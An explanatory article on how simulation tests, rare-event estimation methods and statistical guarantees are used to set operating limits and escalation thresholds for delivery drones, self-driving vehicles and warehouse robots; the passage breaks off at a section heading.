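# Using simulation tests to set operating limits and escalation thresholds for autonomous systems before deployment

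## Operating limits, escalation thresholds and simulation tests

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step, such as a delivery drone, self-driving car, trading program, insulin pump or AI software agent. People still set bounds on it beforehand, such as how fast it may travel, how close it may come to others, how much it may spend and when it must hand over to a human. A limit is any number that sets such a bound. Engineers and regulators choose many limits before the system enters use, often with the help of simulation, in which a computer works through situations that would be too dangerous, slow or costly to stage.

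### The numbers around one delivery drone

The Matternet M2 is a four-rotor drone that carries small packages. UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, had permission to fly it under *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The exemption was due to expire on 30 September 2025. UPS wanted its pilots to follow flights in other states from a control room in Kentucky. On some routes, a radar display would replace the observers who had watched the sky from the ground.

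The M2 could not fly higher than 400 feet above the ground. It also had to stay "well clear" of other aircraft, which UPS defined as 2,000 feet of horizontal separation or 250 feet of vertical separation, so the drone broke the rule only when another aircraft was inside both distances. The FAA gave no wind speed limit in the exemption, but the pilot could take off only if the battery would cover the flight in the forecast conditions and leave a reserve. Manufacturers do publish wind limits. Matternet's *M3 Drone*, the specification page for a different model, lists 10 metres per second with gusts to 15.

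An operating limit is a bound that a system must keep to while running. The number in the limit, such as 400 feet or 10 metres per second, is its constraint value.

The radar display showed the other aircraft as a blue icon when the radar picked it up, and as a white icon when it was heading for the zone in which alerts begin. Inside that zone, if the projected paths kept the two aircraft well clear, the icon turned yellow with an audible "caution, caution", and the pilot could manoeuvre or wait. If the projected paths did not keep them well clear, the icon turned red, the sound changed to "warning, warning", and the pilot had to manoeuvre.

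The change from yellow to red is an escalation threshold, which is the value of a monitored quantity at which the system must stop, fall back to a safe state or call a person. Here the quantity is projected separation. Current separation would be a poor choice because an aircraft closing at 150 knots covers 2,000 feet in about eight seconds. The M2 also had a threshold that needed no pilot. It released a parachute when its onboard fault monitor detected that the aircraft could no longer fly within safe parameters.

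A compliance limit is the level of performance that a regulator or standard requires before or during use. The FAA told UPS to submit evidence that its warning system met "pertinent sections of industry standards", including the sets of encounters used in testing, but did not specify a standard or a score. The Air Line Pilots Association objected that UPS had filed its test results confidentially and cited no standards to support its claims. The FAA answered that it had reviewed all the material, including the confidential data.

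The *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), from the standards body ASTM, contains scores of the kind missing from the exemption. "Detect and avoid" means sensing other aircraft and steering away from them. The specification uses the risk ratio, which is the rate of dangerous outcomes with a safety system divided by the rate without it, so lower is better. For near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the ratio may be at most 0.18 when the other aircraft broadcasts its position, and at most 0.30 when it has only a transponder or no such equipment. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 200 near mid-air collisions when the drone does nothing, the system must reduce that number to at most 36 in the first case and 60 in the second. For losing well clear, a less serious event,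 the maximum ratios are 0.40 and 0.50.

These kinds of limit are easy to confuse, partly because all of them use the same distance of 2,000 feet. The operating limit applies to every flight. If the M2 came within 1,500 feet of a helicopter at the same height, it had broken the limit, and UPS had to report the event within 24 hours. The compliance limit applies to a whole population of encounters, so a system can meet it and still lose well clear occasionally. A ratio of 0.40 allows two-fifths of the losses of well clear that would have occurred with no system. Designers have the most freedom to change the escalation threshold. When the well-clear distance and the pass mark are fixed, they can still make the warning sound earlier or later until the simulated score is good enough.

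The same division applies outside aviation. An AI agent that orders office supplies might have a spending cap of $5,000 a month (an operating limit), an instruction to ask a manager about any order above $500 (an escalation threshold), and a minimum success rate it must reach in trial purchases before its owner gives it a real account (a compliance limit).

### What a simulation test contains

A simulation test runs a system, or a model of it, in an artificial environment and counts how often it fails. The tester needs the system or its model, the environment, the scenarios and a rule for counting failures.

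The system may be the real software connected to simulated sensors, or it may be a model. A drone model consists of equations for how quickly the drone turns and climbs, how far its radar reaches and how long the pilot takes to respond. The score covers only what the tester includes in the model. ASTM includes expected pilot performance, normal radio links and time delays in its risk ratios, but leaves out breakdowns such as a failed sensor or a pilot who does not respond. Breakdowns have a separate compliance limit of fewer than one loss of function per 100 flight hours in low-risk airspace and fewer than one per 1,000 in medium-risk airspace. A drone with an excellent risk ratio could therefore still fail the reliability limit.

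The surroundings include terrain, weather and other traffic. In aviation, the traffic often comes from an encounter model, a statistical model that uses recorded flights to generate realistic meetings between aircraft. A scenario is a description of events that a simulator can run, with adjustable parameters. "A helicopter crosses the route from the left" becomes a scenario once the tester can set the helicopter's speed, height, angle and starting distance.

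The last element is the rule for counting failures. One rule counts a failure when aircraft come within the near mid-air collision boundary of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and another when they cross the well-clear boundary. Applying both rules to the same simulated flights can give quite different failure counts, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

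In its drone standards, ASTM recommends simulation where physical tests are impractical, for instance because there are too many combinations to fly, but requires a sample of physical test data to support the simulation. Under a separate ASTM testing guide, flight tests first check the models, and simulations that run faster than real time then produce the risk ratios. The models are checked because of the reality gap, the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in the world.

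### Typical conditions and stress tests

A tester can fill a simulator with scenarios in two ways, and someone choosing a limit usually needs both.

One way to choose test conditions is to sample them in proportion to how often they occur. ASTM, for example, requires simulated encounters to have realistic speeds, climb rates and angles of approach for the airspace where the drone will fly. From such a sample, an analyst can estimate a rate, such as near collisions per thousand encounters, and compare it with a compliance limit. However, rare dangers may hardly appear even in a large sample. ASTM also acknowledges that the risk ratio is uninformative in nearly empty airspace, because its denominator, the rate without the system, is already close to zero.

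The other way is a stress test, which uses rare, extreme or hostile conditions to find where a system fails. Stress tests can be physical as well as simulated. Mass Market Retailers' *Amazon's MK30 drone ready for liftoff following safety tests* describes how Amazon had helicopters and airplanes flown towards its MK30 delivery drone, and injected failures to see whether backup flight controls would take over in the air. A stress test can locate a breaking point, but it can't give a failure rate, because the tester chose the conditions for difficulty rather than frequency. It also covers only difficulties that somebody thought of or could reproduce. When Amazon began deliveries in Phoenix, dust occasionally interfered with the drone's altitude sensors.

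A stress test that simulates flights in increasingly strong wind might show that a drone can no longer hold its route when the wind reaches 18 metres per second. The operator must then set the wind limit below 18. Whether to choose 15 or 12 depends on how much the forecasts err, how often the wind on the route blows between those speeds and how many flights the operator would lose, all of which can be estimated from data on typical conditions.

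Either kind of result holds only for the conditions that the scenarios cover. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as roads, weather and hours. For the M2, this included low-level airspace and ground visibility of at least one mile in uncontrolled airspace. The FAA had reduced the visibility requirement from two miles in the previous version of the exemption, against the wishes of the Transport Workers Union, reasoning that very few other aircraft fly below 400 feet in poor visibility except near airports. Widening a domain like this can put a system into conditions that its tests never sampled, so ASTM requires gaps in the test encounters to be stated as limitations on the equipment.

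Simulation results then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can rely on very different safety features. According to DroneXL's *Four delivery drones, one table* (2026), a comparison drawn from FAA filings, the safety case for one of Wing's delivery drones relies on a light airframe and on lowering packages by tether, with no parachute. Zipline's competing drone, which weighs up to 63 pounds at take-off, has a parachute. A simulated risk ratio would support only the part of either safety case that deals with other aircraft.

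### Too loose and too tight

A limit that is too loose can allow harm, for example when a warning sounds too late or a drone takes off in wind it cannot handle. If the limit is too tight, it causes needless escalation, meaning the system stops or calls for help in a case it would have handled safely. ASTM divides unwanted warnings into false alerts, which come from a fault or a radar track that is not an aircraft, and nuisance alerts, which come from equipment that works as designed but warns unnecessarily.

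Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the M2's warning sounded at a projected separation of 3,000 feet instead of 2,000, the pilot would escape some encounters in which the projection overestimated the separation, but would also turn away from many aircraft that were going to pass safely at 2,500 feet. Only better radar or better prediction reduces both errors at once. A simulation can count both errors for each candidate threshold, so the designer does not have to guess how much one rises as the other falls.

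Stricter weather limits keep drones on the ground for longer. FreightWaves' *Drones are flying into weather data deserts. Can they be stopped?* reports a study that compared manufacturers' tolerances with the weather in the world's most populous cities. Common drones, with a wind tolerance of 22 miles per hour, could fly for about 5.7 hours a day. Models described as weather-resistant, which tolerate 31 miles per hour as well as rain and a wider range of temperatures, could fly for up to 20.4 hours. Because these figures compare different aircraft, an operator can't gain those hours simply by raising the limit on a weaker drone, but they suggest roughly how much flying time an unnecessarily low limit on a stronger one would lose.

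Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that halts in a moving lane may cause a crash behind it, and a drone that aborts its flight has to come down somewhere. DroneXL reports that Zipline drones came down by parachute over two Texas towns in 2026, Greenville in July and Cypress in September, with no injuries. Such a descent is a success if a fault would otherwise have caused a crash, but if not, it needlessly exposes people below to a heavy falling object.

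Drone companies disagree about whether drones flying beyond the pilot's sight should have to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA has proposed a general rule for these flights, known as Part 108. Wing's *A rule for the future* opposes a blanket detection requirement, partly because the extra weight and complexity might increase overall risk. Amazon favours advanced detect-and-avoid equipment, and also wants every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to be electronically visible. Both companies have money at stake. Wing's smaller model weighs 14 pounds loaded and Amazon's MK30 weighs 83, so the same sensor would add proportionally much more weight to Wing's drone. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule was still under federal review.

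### Where the numbers come from

Many limits were first copied from human practice. Before UPS had the radar, it needed enough observers to watch the airspace for two miles around the drone, and the FAA wanted the radar to provide the same level of safety as those observers. Human practice gives regulators a benchmark when nobody has yet worked out what a machine should achieve.

Other limits come from a formula. A designer might set the warning distance by multiplying closing speed by the time between detection and the start of the turn, then adding the distance to protect. At 150 knots, with 20 seconds of delay and 2,000 feet to protect, the warning distance is about 7,000 feet. A formula can also combine several properties into one limit. An ASTM (2020) practice for low-risk drones caps kinetic energy at 25,000 foot-pounds, which restricts weight and speed together. Amazon's MK30 drone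 has roughly 15,000 foot-pounds at its top speed of 73 miles per hour, using the textbook formula of half the mass times the square of the speed.

The well-clear distance came from simulation. *Safe separation defined*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that a government research panel settled on 2,000 and 250 feet as a working definition. The researchers had run millions of simulated crossings between small drones and crewed aircraft to estimate the risk. One of them told AOPA that they could then look at "what's an acceptable risk level", which was a human judgement. Checks on the definition continued for years. In January 2026, *Unifly Completes FAA-Led Detect-and-Avoid Safety Standards Project* (McNabb, 2026) reported that the company Unifly had finished validating the well-clear requirements in an FAA research programme.

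Regulators can also set limits through trial in service, starting with a strict limit and relaxing it as the operating record grows. The FAA at first required extra checks and supervised flying for UPS's drone pilots, then dropped both requirements after more than two years of satisfactory results. People disagree about how much to settle before deployment and how much to leave to later adjustments of this kind.

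Some limits specify what an operator must do after an accident or near miss. UPS had to notify the FAA immediately of any near mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft, investigate every incident, and file a list of corrective actions with a timeline.

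## Calculating a limit from simulated runs

To calculate a limit, an engineer looks for the least restrictive setting at which the system still fails rarely enough. The usual order of work is:

1. Fix a tolerable failure rate, such as one collision per 100,000 encounters, before seeing any results.
2. Pick several candidate limits and simulate many encounters at each of them.
3. Plot the failures and the needless escalations against the limit.
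4. Calculate an upper bound on each failure rate, to allow for the luck of the draw.
5. From the limits whose upper bound is below the tolerable rate, choose the one with the fewest needless escalations.
6. Test that limit again on fresh scenarios.

The tolerable rate in step 1 is a human judgement. The later steps are hard mainly because good systems rarely fail. A million simulated encounters may contain three collisions, and the engineer has to set a limit using only those three.

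### Monte Carlo estimates

The plainest way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo simulation. The tester draws scenarios at their natural frequencies, runs the system through each and counts the failures. If k out of N runs end in failure, the estimated failure rate is

r̂ = k / N

The estimate varies from one batch of runs to the next. Its typical relative error, meaning the error as a fraction of the true rate r, is

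√((1 − r) / (N × r))

When failures are rare, the typical error in the estimated failure rate, as a fraction of the true rate, is almost exactly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. The typical error is 32% for a test expected to produce ten failures and 10% for one expected to produce a hundred. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 runs, reducing the error to 10% takes ten million runs.

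A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nr) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when n × r is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in n runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to rule out rates above 1%, and about 300,000 to rule out rates above 1 in 100,000.

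In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. They ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations, which took 26 hours, and saw no collisions. By the 3/n rule, the truck could still collide in as many as 1 in 670 such cut-ins. A simple driving model from the research literature crashed in 40% of its Monte Carlo runs, so the commercial planner is clearly much better, but 2,000 runs are far too few to show that it is safe enough for a motorway.

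### A stopping distance for a robot

In this invented example, a warehouse robot must stop whenever a person comes within a set distance. This distance is the escalation threshold. The robot's owner tolerates at most 10 collisions per million encounters. An engineer simulates a million encounters at each of five distances. The upper bounds in the table are also per million encounters.

| Stopping distance | Collisions | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound | Needless stops |
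|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 40 | 52.1 | 57.3 | 0.5% |
| 3 m | 18 | 26.7 | 30.6 | 1% |
| 4 m | 7 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 2% |
| 5 m | 3 | 7.8 | 10.05 | 4% |
| 6 m | 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7% |

On the raw counts, 4 m passes because 7 collisions is below the limit of 10, and it would cause the fewest needless stops of the distances that pass. However, a robot with a true rate of exactly 10 per million would show 7 or fewer collisions in 22% of such tests, so the count of 7 is weak evidence that the true rate is below 10 per million.

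The upper bounds account for chance variation by using the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. The 95% bound for seven collisions is 13.1, the true rate at which a tester would see seven or fewer only 5% of the time. This is above 10, so 4 m fails. The bound for three collisions is 7.8, so 5 m passes, and so does 6 m.

Comparing several limits adds its own bias. Suppose the engineer tries five versions of the robot's software, and all five have a true rate of 12 collisions per million encounters. In a million runs, each version has a 35% chance of showing ten collisions or fewer, and there is an 88% chance that at least one version does. An engineer who picks the version with the fewest collisions will therefore usually believe that it meets a standard of ten per million, even though all five versions miss it. Upper bounds reduce this problem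 but don't remove it. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of five is wrong can reach about 25%.

The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With five distances, each must pass at 99% confidence, which keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%. At 99%, the bound for three collisions is 10.05, so 5 m narrowly fails and only 6 m still passes.

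At 6 m the robot makes 30,000 more needless stops per million encounters than at 5 m, but has only about two fewer collisions. The engineer can avoid these extra stops by fixing the order of the tests before seeing any results, starting with the most cautious distance and working down, and stopping at the first failure. Each test can then use the ordinary 95% bound. The 6 m distance passes with a bound of 4.7, 5 m passes at 7.8, and 4 m fails at 13.1, so the engineer sets the limit at 5 m.

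The ordered method is valid because the engineer can approve a dangerous distance only if the first dangerous one on the list passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many distances follow. But if the most cautious distance fails through bad luck, the engineer has to stop with no approved limit. Choosing the order after looking at the counts would bring back the selection bias.

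Fresh scenarios protect against a less visible form of selection. Engineers often watch the simulated collisions, adjust the software and rerun the same scenarios until the software suits those particular encounters. The final check needs enough runs that a good limit is likely to pass. If the robot's true rate at 5 m is 3 per million, it will still fail a fresh test of a million encounters about 18% of the time, because five collisions are enough to push the 95% bound over 10 per million. With three million fresh encounters, the robot can have up to 20 collisions and still pass. It would be expected to have about 9, so it is very unlikely to fail.

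### Importance sampling

A million runs are affordable when each takes a fraction of a second. When a run takes minutes, or the tolerable rate is one in a billion, testers have to make failures more common on purpose. In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a distribution q that contains more dangerous situations than the natural distribution p, then weights each failure to undo the distortion:

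r̂ = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × 1[xᵢ fails]

Here xᵢ is the scenario in run i, and 1[xᵢ fails] equals 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a person steps suddenly into the robot's path in 1 of every 1,000 real encounters, and the tester makes this happen in half of the simulated ones. Each collision after a sudden step then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100,000 runs produce 250 such collisions, their weights add up to 0.5, and dividing by 100,000 gives 5 collisions per million encounters. Plain Monte Carlo would produce, on average, half a collision in the same number of runs.

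The same weights can also ruin an estimate. Encounters without a sudden step are half as common in the test as in reality, so each has a weight of about 2. One collision in that group would raise the estimate from 5 per million to 25. This problem is worst when failures that are fairly common in reality almost never occur in the altered distribution, because their weights are then very large.

The ideal distribution would contain only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur, but a tester would need to know the failure rate to construct it. Testers therefore approximate it in rounds. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of scenarios, keep the most dangerous few per cent, shift the distribution towards those and repeat.

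In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to test a simulated self-driving car. The car shared a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five others, whose driving the researchers had modelled on recordings of real traffic. The method changed the sampling distribution so that the other cars boxed in the test car and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

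The gain in precision was smaller for one event with a true rate near 1 in 100,000. Using 100,000 runs each, plain and weighted sampling both gave an estimate of 20 per million, with standard errors of 14 and 9 respectively. The learning stage had used another 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a smaller error, so for this event the method saves effort only if the tester can reuse the learned distribution.

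Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved a much larger gain in their 2023 paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to teach the surrounding cars when to make a dangerous move. The cars otherwise drove as in natural traffic. Very few moments of ordinary driving are close to a crash, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which discarded 99.3% of all time steps in one training comparison.

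In simulated highway drives of 400 metres, the test car crashed about once in every 310 drives among the trained cars and once in 6.3 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. With the trained cars, Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 drives on average to reach a set precision, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. An earlier version of their training used only data from the surrounding cars' current behaviour and underestimated the crash rate. They corrected this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed pattern of behaviour.

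Underestimating a failure rate is the dangerous error when setting a limit, and the underestimate can be huge. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) simulated a car changing lanes on a motorway and estimated how often it would break four traffic rules. In a reference set of 100,000 runs, it broke a rule against holding up traffic 3.6 times per thousand. The cross-entropy method estimated the rate at about 4 in a billion billion. As training went on, more runs ended in violations while the estimated rate fell, which suggests that the method was sampling a few very unlikely violations and missing the common ones. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also reports that estimates become unstable when failures occur in several separate regions.

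More recently, researchers have tried to detect or limit this error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee for a finite number of samples, so a tester can state how far the estimate may be from the true rate and with what confidence.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended importance sampling to language models, the text-generating programs on which AI agents run. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can very occasionally lead to a harmful action. The researchers changed the model's parameters until a chosen rare output became common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. During training, they monitored the weights and kept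 the altered model closer to the original when a few samples began to dominate.

They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting where they could check the results best, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including training. After training, it needed only 128 samples per estimate. For these rarest events, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to check a limit with a twofold margin. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because measuring the spread of the estimates takes many samples.

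### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does without weights. The tester places several levels between ordinary operation and failure, estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies the chances together:

r = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

For the warehouse robot, the levels could be shrinking distances to the nearest person. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters and keeps the 100 in which the robot came closest. The tester then copies those runs to bring the total back to 1,000, restarting each copy from the moment the run crossed the level and continuing it with new random events. If one run in ten gets through each of five stages, the failure rate is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. This takes about 5,000 runs and has a typical error of 21%, provided the copies behave like independent runs. Plain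 Monte Carlo would need about 2.2 million runs for the same precision.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) explain this saving in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. For a given number of runs, the relative variance (the square of the relative error) grows with log(1/r) for a splitting estimate and with 1/r for plain Monte Carlo. They tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, with a form of splitting that makes small changes to whole scenarios instead of restarting them midway. Splitting reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten for the rarest events, and adding an importance sampler trained on the failures it had found reduced it by a factor of about 100. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo did better than splitting.

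Norden and colleagues counted a failure whenever the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. This happened in about 1 of every 10,000 simulations, or once per 1,250 miles. In some of these failures, low sun blinded the camera. The vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that information poorly and accelerated into the other car. Testing either program alone would have missed the fault. The simulated car had no radar, unlike most cars with OpenPilot, and the researchers acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of the crashes.

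Innes and Ramamoorthy found splitting far more reliable than importance sampling in their lane-change tests. For the rule against holding up traffic, splitting estimated 4.7 violations per thousand runs, close to the reference value of 3.6. It was much less accurate for the rule broken least often, which forbids driving faster than traffic in the left lane. It estimated 350 violations per million runs, compared with a reference value of 48, and the estimate varied widely between repeats. The reference value itself came from only about five violations in 100,000 runs. An overestimate this large could lead an engineer to set a needlessly tight limit, though it would not endanger anyone.

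The results also depended on how many runs the tester discarded at each stage. When this number was poorly chosen, all the surviving runs became equally close to failure, so the tester could not choose which to copy and the calculation stalled.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers use adaptive stress testing to look for the most likely way a system can fail. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and receives a reward for causing a failure with disturbances as ordinary as possible. Researchers first used the method on aircraft collision avoidance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship systems, treating the system under test as a black box, so the tester doesn't need to know its internal workings.

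*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for collisions involving a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car's software reacted only to people already in the road, and the search found a collision in which a pedestrian stepped quickly off the kerb, too late for the car to respond. A tester who sees that collision can change the braking rule, for example to include people near the kerb who are moving towards it.

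Many of the failures the search finds are less useful. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tends to return collisions the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of it, and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken a set of rules for safe distance and braking. After that, every collision in their test involved some improper driving by the car. In a separate experiment, they added a reward for failures that differed from those already found.

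In the truck tests by Warner and colleagues, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at about two cents of computing time per collision. But the noise it used was far less likely than the noise in plain Monte Carlo runs, and many of its collisions followed similar patterns. A competing method trains a diffusion model, the kind of program often used to generate images, to produce dangerous noise. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each, and its noise was more likely and more varied. In four of the nine, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could to avoid the collision. The other five were failures of the planner.

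The 94.6% and nine-in-300 figures measure how well a search program had learned to cause crashes. As with any stress test, they don't estimate how often the truck would crash on a road, but they can still help an engineer set some limits. When Warner and colleagues sorted the collisions into patterns, errors in the other vehicle's position along the road mattered more than sideways errors, which suggests that the requirement for sensor accuracy should be strictest along the road.

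Some simulated failures would never happen to the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) proposes correcting a simulator's predictions with a small number of tests on the target system, then using the corrected predictions to choose the next tests. In driving, object-handling and four-legged robot tasks, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

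### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold from test cases, with a guarantee on the average harm in the next case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises, and a loss that can't exceed some maximum B. They calculate the average loss R̂(λ) in n test cases and choose the smallest λ for which

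[n/(n + 1)] × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerable average loss. If the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of collisions. In effect, the tester adds one imaginary case and assumes that it ends in a collision. That case stands for the next real encounter. If the next encounter is equally likely to resemble any of the n + 1 cases, its expected loss is their average, and the rule keeps that average at or below α.

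Under this method, 4 m is acceptable for the warehouse robot, because seven collisions plus the imaginary one make 8 in 1,000,001, which is below 10 per million. It failed the 95% test because that bound must hold for at least 95% of the sets of test cases the engineer might have drawn, whereas conformal risk control limits the average over all those sets and the next encounter. If a hundred companies each chose a stopping distance this way, their average collision rate would be at most 10 per million, although some of their robots could be well above it.

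An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on software that outlines growths in images of the gut shows the difference. They used 1,000 images to set the threshold so that the software would miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels on average, then repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, within the target, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, the miss rate was above 10% in about 45% of the divisions. A hospital that uses the software every day might accept that, but a regulator deciding whether to approve one robot would probably want confidence in that robot's limit.

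The Learn then Test framework offers this kind of confidence. For each candidate limit, it tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is too high, and approves the limit only if the data reject that hypothesis after correcting for the number of limits tested. The ordered test of the robot's stopping distances is one example. If the true rate were 10 per million, the chance of seeing three collisions or fewer would be 1.03%. That is just above the 1% allowed when the engineer divides a 5% error equally among five distances. It passes under Holm's correction, a standard stepwise method that requires 1% for the strongest result and 1.25% for the next. The engineer could therefore have reached 5 m without declaring an order in advance, but would have had to declare the correction in advance.

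Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never makes any individual case worse. Stopping distances can break this condition, because a robot that stops 6 m from a person may be in the path of a forklift it would have avoided by stopping at 4 m. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes one remedy, which is to assign each case its worst loss at the chosen setting or any more cautious one. The forklift collision at 6 m would then count against 4 m and 5 m too. This keeps the guarantee but may make the limit very cautious. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to losses that rise and fall, and to several settings at once, provided that adding one more test case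 would hardly change the chosen settings.

The test cases must also be separate from the data used to develop the system. *ReCIRC* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for conformal risk control. If engineers tuned the robot's software on a million encounters, they need different encounters to choose its stopping distance.

All these guarantees fail if the test cases come from a different source than future cases. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the test cases and the next real case wouldn't change their joint probability. Deliberately difficult scenarios don't meet this condition, and neither do encounters recorded on the day shift if the robot will work at night. People may also change how they walk once they are used to the robot. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that practical data may violate the assumption and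 extends the method to such data. Importance sampling and splitting have the same weakness. Norden and colleagues point out that no search method can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour.

The robot's 5 m limit leaves little room for error of this kind. Its upper bound of 7.8 collisions per million applies to simulated encounters, and the limit fails if collisions are over 29% more frequent in reality than in simulation. If they are twice as frequent, the bound rises to 15.5 at 5 m, which fails, and 9.5 at 6 m, which narrowly passes.

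More runs could give the engineer a wider margin. Fifteen collisions in five million runs is the same raw rate as three in a million, but the upper bound falls to 4.6 per million. Doubling that gives 9.2, which passes. The engineer still has to compare simulated encounters with real ones to find out whether the right multiplier is 1, 2 or 10, because more simulation can't show this.

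## Safe distances for drones from simulated encounters

The owner of the warehouse robot worked back from a tolerable collision rate to a stopping distance. Engineers who wanted to fly drones among other aircraft had to derive a safe distance in the same way. They started from a US flight rule that a pilot who must give way may not pass over, under or ahead of another aircraft "unless well clear", which the rule doesn't define in feet. Weibel, Edwards and Fernandes (2011), in *Establishing a Risk-Based Separation Standard for Unmanned Aircraft Self Separation*, suggest that regulators probably left it vague on purpose, so that pilots could use their judgement. A drone has nobody on board to judge the distance by eye, so its software and its testers need a numerical boundary.

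An FAA-sponsored workshop had defined well clear as a distance that would not set off a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. Weibel and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found this hard to apply, because collision-avoidance systems differ and each new one could shift the boundary. They proposed treating well clear as a separation standard instead. This is the smallest distance that keeps the risk of collision acceptable, and simulation can estimate that risk.

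### A map of risk around one aircraft

The laboratory had built an encounter model from a year of US radar data. It covered aircraft under visual flight rules, whose pilots keep apart by looking rather than by following a controller's instructions. Weibel and colleagues used it to generate ten million pairs of flight paths, with neither aircraft taking avoiding action. In each simulation, one aircraft flew at the centre of a cylinder 3 nautical miles in radius and 2,000 feet high, and the other entered through its surface.

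The researchers then divided the possible relative positions into small cells and calculated a probability for each:

P(near mid-air collision, given the cell) = paths through the cell that ended in a near mid-air collision / all paths through the cell

If 1,000 aircraft pass through a cell and 50 of them later have a near mid-air collision, the risk in that cell is 5%. Lines connecting cells of equal risk are contours, like lines of equal height on a map.

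For an aircraft 4,000 feet directly ahead at the same height, the risk was 10%. The 5% contour reached about 8,000 feet ahead but about 3,000 feet to the sides and behind, because most conflicts came from head-on traffic and very few from overtaking. Directly ahead, this contour corresponded to about 45 seconds before the closest approach. It extended only about 200 feet above the aircraft.

On such a map, the boundary depends on how much risk is tolerable. It lies 4,000 feet ahead for a 10% risk and 8,000 feet ahead for a 5% risk. Weibel and colleagues proposed the 5% line, with 300 feet vertically to add some margin. This was the lowest risk they could map in the horizontal plane, because even ten million pairs left too little data to draw the 1% contour. No one had decided that 5% was safe enough, and they left the question of the right level of risk for later work.

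### Three candidates

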